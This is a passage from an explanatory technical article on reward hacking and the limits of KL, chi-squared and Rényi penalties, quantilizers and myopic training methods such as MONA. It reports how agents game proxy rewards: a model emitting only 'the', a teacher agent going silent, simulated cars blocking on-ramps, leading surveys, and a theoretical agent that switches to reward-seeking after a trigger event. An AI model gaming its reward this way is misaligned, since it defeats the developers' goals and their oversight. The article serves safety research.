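The proof shows that these policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold KL divergence at a fixed value. For example, an agent might be able to adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it cheats, and how extreme its cheating is. Once cheating supplies most of its proxy reward, the agent can cheat more extremely at the same KL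 divergence by letting quality slip, which barely lowers its score.

Researchers deliberately produced the basic pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters. A reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxy reward added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a fixed divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common.

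One reader of the forum post objected that developers would notice such a policy, because a model has to receive some of the enormous rewards during training to learn it, and a reward of a billion would be obvious in any log. The reply accepted this for present methods and softened a claim that detection could be impossible. It still raised the concern that future systems might work out the high-scoring behaviour internally, without ever producing it where developers could see the score. The objection seems right for current RLHF, because a simple alarm on extreme rewards would catch the cases this theorem relies on.

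### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

The same paper reaches the opposite conclusion for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

The exact solution from the previous section shows why. Let the proxy reward be $X + V$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. Training multiplies the base probability of each answer by

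$$e^{(X+V)/\beta} = e^{X/\beta}\, e^{V/\beta}.$$

Because $X$ and $V$ are independent, the first factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. If $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average under the best policy is $1/\beta$, however large the errors are. The errors use up KL divergence, since the policy also shifts towards answers with a high $X$, but they do no harm. (The argument needs tails that fall faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do. With an exactly exponential tail, no best policy exists once $\beta$ is small enough.)

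Kwa and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among all answers scoring above a threshold $t$. For any level $c$, an answer with a true reward below $c$ needs an error of more than $t-c$ to pass, while an answer with a true reward above $c+1$ can pass with an error one point smaller. If the tail of the error distribution falls faster than any exponential, the smaller error becomes ever more likely relative to the larger one as $t$ rises, so the worse answers almost vanish from the selection. Since this holds for every $c$, the average true reward grows without limit.

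If the proxy's error has a heavy tail, an extra point of true reward hardly changes an answer's chance of passing a high threshold. Almost every answer that passes does so because of an extreme error, so the answers that pass have no better true reward than average. A quantilizer with a very small $q$ would therefore gain nothing from such a proxy either, although one with a moderate $q$ would gain something.

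A simulation of best-of-$n$ with up to 65,536 samples is consistent with this. True reward kept rising when the errors were normal. When they were moderately heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell, with the decline usually starting between 100 and 1,000 samples. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably above zero.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper says that real reward models seem to violate it. It isn't enough for the proxy to be unbiased at every level of true reward and have light-tailed errors. For example, suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. This proxy meets both conditions, but its highest scores still come from mediocre answers, because only those have errors, and the average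 true reward goes to zero as the threshold rises.

This probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, which would not have happened if the errors had been light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors tend to be bad, perhaps because whatever inflates the score makes the text worse. The padding and invented tags in earlier examples would fit this explanation.

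### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Scores on the chat model's texts looked approximately normal. Scores on random tokens were roughly normal for the smaller model and ambiguous for Starling. The chat model's texts are the more relevant test, since nobody uses random tokens as a base policy.

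The highest-scoring text found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Samples can't rule out rarer, more extreme scores, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Still, heavy tails don't appear to be the main problem with reward models of this kind.

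Heavy-tailed rewards are more plausible when the reward comes from events in the world. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent rewarded with trading profit could face the situation in the theorem. Capping the reward would restore the protection, but the agent would then have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another option is to replace KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. At order 1 it equals KL divergence. Higher orders give large ratios more weight, and at infinite order only the largest ratio counts, as with a quantilizer. In the database example, a budget of 10 nats at order 2 caps deletion at about 15%, between the 76% for KL and the 2.2% for the quantilizer. Zhang, Li and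 colleagues prove that bounding the divergence at any order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, including some for which bounding KL divergence sets no limit.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The heavy tails were artificial, and some of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty, because all runs used the same penalty weight and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence.

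### An imitator can permit what people never do

So far we have assumed that the base policy is trustworthy. In practice, it is a model trained to predict the behaviour of people the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model may not keep an agent close to how those people behave.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. Suppose the human administrators never delete the database, but an imitator trained on their records gives deletion a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the administrators to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the administrators. If the agent were allowed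 a divergence of up to one nat from the imitator, it could delete the database 36% of the time.

Because KL divergence is asymmetric, training penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out something people do, but only lightly for allowing something they don't. An imitator that is uncertain about human behaviour therefore assigns some probability to actions people don't take, and an optimizer can choose those actions while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small.

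The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the behaviour it has seen, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If one program predicts the demonstrators well, a slightly longer one can make the same predictions until some new event $E$ happens, such as the first day of 2040, and from then on predict behaviour that maximizes the proxy reward. No amount of data from before $E$ can distinguish the two. If the longer program needs $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator must give at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief to programs of the second kind.

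When $E$ happens, an agent can switch to maximizing reward at a total cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats. The theorem says that for any target $v$ below the best achievable proxy reward, some policy beats the target from then on, with

$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)).$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something:

- $K(U)$ is the length of the proxy reward function, which is very short if the agent simply adds up rewards.
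- $K(E)$ is the length of a description of the new event.
- $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is the length of a program for the target multiplied by $\xi(h)$, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The target can be adjusted to make this product simple, perhaps at some cost in reward.
- $d$ is a small constant for the code that searches for a good plan.

If these came to 40 bits, the agent could pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life with a KL divergence of at most 28 nats, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way. It could also imitate them faithfully until $E$, leaving its whole KL budget for the switch.

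More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the description of the simplest event that has not yet happened gets longer, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing KL divergence with a cap on every ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's would not solve this problem. The imitator gives the reward-maximizing behaviour at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability the agent gives it, so no ratio exceeds $2^{\Delta}$. A quantilizer built on the same imitator with $q = 2^{-\Delta}$ could score at least as well as the agent. The weakness is in the base policy, and the paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure.

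*Total variation distance*, which measures how much probability a policy moves, is an even weaker safeguard than KL divergence. Moving 10% of the probability counts the same wherever it goes, so the agent moves all of it to the actions with the highest proxy reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that only these actions become more likely, even when the base policy perfectly imitates the trusted people. The agent could take a disastrous action 10% of the time even if the base policy never takes it. Any finite limit on KL divergence would rule this out.

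### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether this problem arises with a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in written conversations of 256 tokens each, and the base model of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. The same model was the teacher's base policy. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward.

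The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but if the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They ran it three times with a budget of 20 nats and four times with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

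The teacher agents drifted towards saying nothing instead of becoming more encouraging. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used most of the budget in its first few turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher could only partly establish the pattern of silence.

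GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and picked the better teacher:

| Comparison | More optimized agent preferred | Less optimized agent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 82.3% |

A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. They relied on judgement here and did not measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

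### Total and per-token KL divergence

Developers often report or penalize KL divergence per token, which can make a large change look small. A total divergence of 20 nats is about 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.04 over 512, so the limit looks tighter for the longer output even though the total is the same.

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same limit on total KL divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Starting a simple pattern adds to the divergence only once, so a longer conversation gives the agent more time to benefit from it. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of the total. With a per-token limit that averages 0.04 nats, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens can diverge by 400 nats in total, and it could use most of them on one decision.

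### How far these results reach

The imitator in the theorem is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal form of prediction that no computer can carry out. Real language models don't consider every program, and the theorem doesn't show that they would give the same weight to a sudden switch to reward-seeking. Cohen and colleagues reply that if extremely careful, open-minded prediction has this flaw, better predictors may develop it too.

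The Mixtral experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that an optimizer can steer an imitator into silence, a simple pattern, with only a small KL divergence. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score, so the experiment does not show that near-maximal reward is generally simple to pursue. The reward was also crude, and the task was a single artificial conversation.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggested checking that an agent's output looks normal at several scales. A silent teacher may look ordinary token by token, but a summary of the conversation would look strange. The reader had not tested whether a model would give such summaries a low probability.

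Newer experiments on the ordinary penalty have had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge with no penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. But in the mathematics runs by Ackermann and colleagues, a penalty prevented most of the collapse, so its value seems to depend on the grader's particular flaw and how much reward the model can gain by exploiting it.

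A heavier KL penalty can also make behaviour worse. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training reduced reward hacking on its own, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 undid the improvement. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% because the penalty pulled the model back towards the base model's mix of correct answers and hacks. A heavier penalty of this kind helps only if the base model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise have reached.

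## Penalizing a different distance

The KL penalties described so far compare how likely two policies are to take an action or give an answer. Designers can also compare the situations the two policies lead to, or use a measure that more heavily penalizes behaviour the base policy rarely shows. The choice of distance affects how much reward hacking a penalty prevents and how much useful improvement it blocks.

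### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it tracks their goal in ordinary circumstances. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalize this in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy reward *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

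Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In one traffic simulation, the true reward was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramp by stopping on it, so highway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. This raised the average speed, but the cars stuck on the ramp never finished their commutes.

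*Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the base policy's. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead puts the threshold at the peak of true reward, so it also counts a best-of-$n$ sampler that is past its peak but still better than the base policy.

Correlation can reveal problems that a small average error hides. The flawed judge in the previous section had a tiny average error on samples from the base policy, but it scored every bad answer above the good one. Its correlation with the true reward was therefore −1, so it wouldn't count as a proxy. But if the mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

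### How strong the penalty has to be

Rescale both rewards so that each averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled proxy reward $P$ and the rescaled true reward $T$. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for is $W = P - rT$, and its variance under the base policy is

$$1 + r^2 - 2r \cdot r = 1 - r^2.$$

A new policy can exploit $W$ only by visiting some states and actions more often than the base policy does. Let $Z_\pi$ and $Z_0$ be the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy, now counting each action in each state separately. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

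$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(Z_\pi(s,a) - Z_0(s,a))^2}{Z_0(s,a)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $W$ under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Let $p$ and $t$ be the averages of $P$ and $T$ under the new policy, which are its gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Since $p$ equals $rt$ plus the average of $W$,

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

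To raise this guarantee, the agent should maximize its expected proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original proxy reward under the base policy. The weight $\lambda$ is $0.87\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.5, about half that ($0.44\sigma$) for 0.9, and zero for 1.

Suppose a new policy gains 0.4 standard deviations of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 0.25. With $r = 0.9$, its true reward must rise by at least 0.20 standard deviations. With $r = 0.5$, the lower bound is −0.07, so the policy might be slightly worse than the base policy.

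The theorem covers only policies that do things the base policy sometimes does. It also doesn't ensure that any policy has a guaranteed improvement. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guarantee above zero. The agent's safest choice there is to keep the base policy and forgo the improvement.

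### Small changes in actions can lead to very different states

One of the test environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent chooses insulin doses, the true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy reward prioritizes keeping the cost of insulin low. An agent can save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Every dose is close to what the base policy would give, but the small reductions add up and blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on glucose levels would therefore be large, even though a penalty on the doses would be very small.

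A simpler case shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a patient starts in a healthy state and can't return after leaving it. The patient leaves with probability 1% at each step under the base policy and 2% under a new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 nats per step in the healthy state, but with a discount rate of 1% per step, the patient's share of time in that state falls from a half to a third. If the leaving probabilities and the discount rate were all ten times smaller, the shares would be about the same, but the divergence per step would be about a tenth as large.

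A heavier penalty would protect this patient, but it too could fail if the process were slower. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. Their proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared. Limiting the total KL divergence over the run limits the change in states, but it also counts every harmless difference toward the limit.

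For chatbots, the total KL divergence between token choices equals the KL divergence between the states they lead to, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The distinction matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, since different actions can lead to the same situation and the environment's responses can vary.

### Why chi-squared charges more for rare behaviour

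Suppose a new policy spends 10% of its time in some state and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The cost depends on how rare that state was before:

| Base policy's share of time | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Square root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 100 |

KL weights each state by the logarithm of how much more common it has become, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. From the top row to the bottom, the KL divergence rises about sevenfold and the square root of chi-squared about a hundredfold. (Chi-squared is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2 from the previous section, which equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$.)

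### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulated control tasks and in RLHF. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty weight for each method. For the occupancy penalties, it shows the better of two versions, one based on states and the other on state-action pairs.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato gridworld |
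|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

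Without a penalty, reward hacking was severe in all four tasks. Penalizing actions prevented this, but in glucose monitoring and pandemic control the agent ended up performing about as well as it had at the start. Penalizing occupancy worked better in every task. Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared, except in the gridworld, where both changes helped a lot.

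In the RLHF experiment, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The gains are small, but chi-squared worked over a much wider range of weights. It beat the base policy at every tested weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the trained models' win rate over five runs ranged from 52% to 54% with chi-squared and from 12% to 54% with KL, so one of the KL runs had failed badly.

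Results at the best weights somewhat overstate how well a designer could expect to do, because the researchers picked those weights by true reward, which designers normally can't see. In the traffic task, the occupancy version of chi-squared scored −1.15 at a weight of 0.00004 but −54.35 at a quarter of that weight, so a designer who guessed that lower weight would have had almost no protection.

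Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. A formula gives the divergence between action probabilities directly, but the agent has to estimate how often it visits each state compared with the base policy. The researchers trained a second network, called a discriminator, to guess which of the two policies a given state and action came from. A perfect discriminator's output equals the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures. Each round of training requires fresh runs of both policies and an update to the discriminator. The researchers had to clip the penalty to keep numerical errors from crashing training.

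### What the remaining gap measures

In glucose monitoring, the best penalized run recovered 86% of the difference between the base policy and the run trained on the true reward. In pandemic control, the best penalized run recovered only 21%. It scored −10.24, compared with −12.26 for the base policy and −2.65 for the run trained on the true reward.

Designers need the penalty only when they can't train on the true reward, so this gap isn't simply what they give up for safety. Their alternative is to train on the proxy reward without a penalty, which scored −29.57, so the penalty improved the score by about 19 points.

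Some of the gap comes from what the proxy omits. The pandemic proxy ignores the political damage lockdowns cause, so the agent gets no credit for reducing it. Some of the gap probably comes from the base policy, which imitates a mix of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used. If much better strategies lead to situations that the imitated ones never reached, the penalty discourages those better strategies along with the harmful ones. The experiments don't separate these causes. Imperfect training also makes the comparison less clear. In the gridworld, for example, a penalized run beat the run trained on the true reward.

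Correcting the proxy could close more of the gap than choosing a better distance. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people to compare behaviour optimized for the proxy with behaviour from a base policy. They use the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers rewards that were too high, and then repeat the process. The base policy is used only for comparison, so the agent can move far from it. On reward-hacking benchmarks from the same source as the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, the method matched or beat all the alternatives they tried, including learning a reward from scratch. Unlike a distance penalty, it needs people to keep judging behaviour.

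*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) also uses no distance limit. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the agent predicts how it would behave after training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to worse behaviour by its current estimate of reward. In seven small tasks, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But it first needed examples free of reward hacking, and for the gridworlds the researchers had to build special versions in which hacking was impossible.

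### Planning for the worst correlated reward

The bound in *Correlated Proxies* is safe but could be tighter. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of all possible true rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy.

Any such reward, after rescaling, has the form $T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,V$, where $V$ has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. An opponent chooses $V$ to hurt the agent. Of the agent's total shift $\chi^2$, a part equal to $p^2$ simply follows the proxy, and the opponent can exploit only the rest. The worst case is therefore

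$$t \;\ge\; r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

In the earlier example with $r = 0.9$, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.20 to 0.23. The two formulas become positive at the same point, when $p$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so they identify the same policies as certain improvements, but they differ in how hard they push the agent. Relative to the proxy reward, the new penalty's weight is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is 1.73 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.48 for 0.9 and zero for 1. This weight grows without limit as the correlation approaches zero, which makes sense because an uncorrelated proxy gives no reason to leave the base policy.

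The next table compares this max-min method with the occupancy penalty from *Correlated Proxies* at the same assumed correlation. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations, with the base policy at zero:

| Task and assumed $r$ | Base policy, true reward | Occupancy penalty, true reward | Occupancy penalty, worst case | Max-min, true reward | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
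| Traffic, 0.3 | −1,004 | −689 | −51,300 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | −12.0 | −11.5 | −292,000 | −11.0 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands), 0.9 | −79.7 | −50.9 | −255 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

The worst case improved greatly, while the actual true reward changed little. But all the worst-case figures are negative. An agent that copied the base policy would score zero, so an exact solution to the max-min problem would score at least zero. The trained agents therefore did not reach an exact solution, and their gains in true reward were not guaranteed.

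Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited states that the base policy never reached, partly because the method undertrained its discriminator. Training the discriminator more reduced those visits but lowered the true reward in the traffic and gridworld tasks.

### Having to know the correlation

Both methods depend on $r$, which designers seldom know. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, because training with $r$ around 0.3 or 0.4 worked well in the traffic and gridworld tasks. But with $r = 0.3$, their max-min agent scored well below the base policy in pandemic control (−19.3) and glucose monitoring (−118), so this doesn't seem to be a good general rule. A lower $r$ should make the agent more cautious and keep it near the base policy, so these results also suggest that training failed.

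A better option is to measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour and calculate its correlation with the proxy. With 100 labelled examples and a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. Using the lower end is more cautious and raises the penalty weight in *Correlated Proxies* from $0.44\sigma$ to $0.52\sigma$.

Rare disasters can make such a measurement badly misleading. Suppose the correlation would be 0.9 without a disaster that happens once in a million steps and lowers the true reward by 1,000 of its usual standard deviations. The disaster doubles the variance of the true reward, which reduces the actual correlation to about 0.64. A sample of a thousand steps would miss the disaster 99.9% of the time.

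### Which penalty stops best-of-n from getting worse

Best-of-$n$ has no explicit penalty, and only the number of samples limits its distance from the base policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-$n$ suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is too large, and proposes a more pessimistic method whose performance doesn't decline with more samples.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-$n$ by judging it on win rate, how often the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the base policy. Suppose the reward model misranks a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs of base-policy answers. Best-of-$n$ makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the base policy, so these mistakes lower the win rate by at most about $n\varepsilon$. Taking too few samples also lowers the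 win rate, because they may not include a good answer. At the best $n$, the guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best any method can achieve by sampling and scoring answers.

To stop the decline at large $n$, they penalize a policy only for the probability it gives an answer in excess of $M$ times that answer's base probability. The best policy under this penalty picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the base policy's answers, which makes it a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. Extra samples then do no harm. For example, if the reward model misranks one pair in a thousand and $M$ is 10, its mistakes reduce the win rate by about 1% whether the system draws 100 answers or 100,000. For best-of-$n$, the corresponding upper bound on this loss reaches 100% at a thousand samples.

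The choice of distance determines the kind of policy that results. A KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of the proxy reward, a chi-squared penalty by a factor that rises linearly with the reward and has a floor at zero, and Sriraman and Block's penalty by either $M$ or zero. They also prove that the chi-squared method can fall short of theirs on win rate by any factor, so chi-squared, which worked best in most of the control tasks, is not the best distance for every purpose.

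Win rate is a poor measure of safety, though, because it ignores how much worse a bad answer is. A clumsy sentence and a dangerous instruction each count as one loss. The less favourable results for best-of-$n$ come from cases where the proxy is very wrong about a few rare answers, and those cases hardly affect the win rate. For designers who worry about such answers, the quantilizer's bound on expected cost, $k/q$, is a better guide because it accounts for the size of the harm.

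## Myopic objectives: rewarding only the next step

All the penalties described so far compare the agent with a base policy. A myopic objective doesn't need one, because it works by changing which rewards an action gets credit for, so that training never rewards an agent for setting up a high score later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow. In state $s_i$, it favours the action

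$$\arg\max_a \left\{ r(s_i, a) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right\},$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A fully myopic objective drops the sum:

$$\arg\max_a \; r(s_i, a).$$

Suppose an AI system manages a hotel. In the first step it writes a guest survey, which a supervisor scores for quality. In the second step it runs the hotel for a month, and its reward is the average rating guests give on that survey. It can write neutral questions or leading ones ("How wonderful was your stay?"). These numbers are invented:

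| First action | Reward for the survey | Reward from guests | Total | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral survey | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Leading survey | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

With a discount factor of 1, ordinary training favours the leading survey because its total reward is higher. Myopic training favours the neutral survey because its immediate reward is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the leading survey. Myopic training still rewards the agent for good ratings in the second step, but by then the survey is fair.

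Myopic training removes only the incentive to corrupt the later score. If the supervisor had given both surveys 0.9, the agent would have had no incentive to choose one over the other. If the supervisor had rated the survey with leading questions higher, the agent would have learned to write that one.

A purely myopic agent is also of little use for long tasks. If nobody scored the survey, the agent would have no reason to write a good one, since the benefits come later. So someone has to tell the agent which early steps are worth taking.

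### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent maximizes $V(a)$, which is how good the operator would consider action $a$ "upon reflection". The usual alternative is an agent that maximizes an explicit utility function over outcomes.

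Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage under this design. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly too, but it doesn't pursue a distorted goal with all its ability or hide the problem. However, an action must look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the agent can't make full use of knowledge the overseer lacks.

The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.999 for the detour, so the agent takes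 the detour.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval reward*, an overseer's judgement, made before the outcome is known, of how useful the action will be later. All of the agent's foresight is supposed to come from the second term. In practice the researchers collect whole episodes, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run a standard training update on the pieces.

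The approval can come from a person, a reward model, a language model following written principles, or something as slow as a research project. The overseer can also ask the agent to explain its action first, although this gives the agent more room to be misleadingly persuasive.

With good enough approval, a myopic agent can do as well as one that plans ahead. Suppose the approval for an action is the total later reward that an expert policy $\pi$ would collect after it. Then MONA chooses the action with the highest $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected total from taking $a$ now and following the expert afterwards. This can't be worse than the expert's own choice:

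$$\max_a Q_\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_\pi(s, \pi(s)) = V_\pi(s),$$

where $V_\pi(s)$ is the expert's expected total from state $s$. Because this holds in every state, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert everywhere. If the expert is optimal, so is the MONA agent.

However, these results measure performance by the proxy reward. In the hotel, an expert manager would also get ratings of 1.0 after a leading survey and 0.7 after a neutral one, so an overseer who used those ratings as approval would teach the agent to write the leading survey. To be safe, an overseer has to judge whether an action helps with what the designers want rather than forecast the score.

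### Which variables the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects and the rewards the agent maximizes are marked. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. In a diagram with one decision, this is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a marked reward.

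Let $s_i$ be the state that action $a_i$ produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward is marked, and for any later step $j$ there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. Under MONA, only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ are marked for the choice of $a_i$. Arrows still lead to later states, because the action affects them, but no path from those states reaches a marked reward. By the theorem, the agent has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ and on nothing later.

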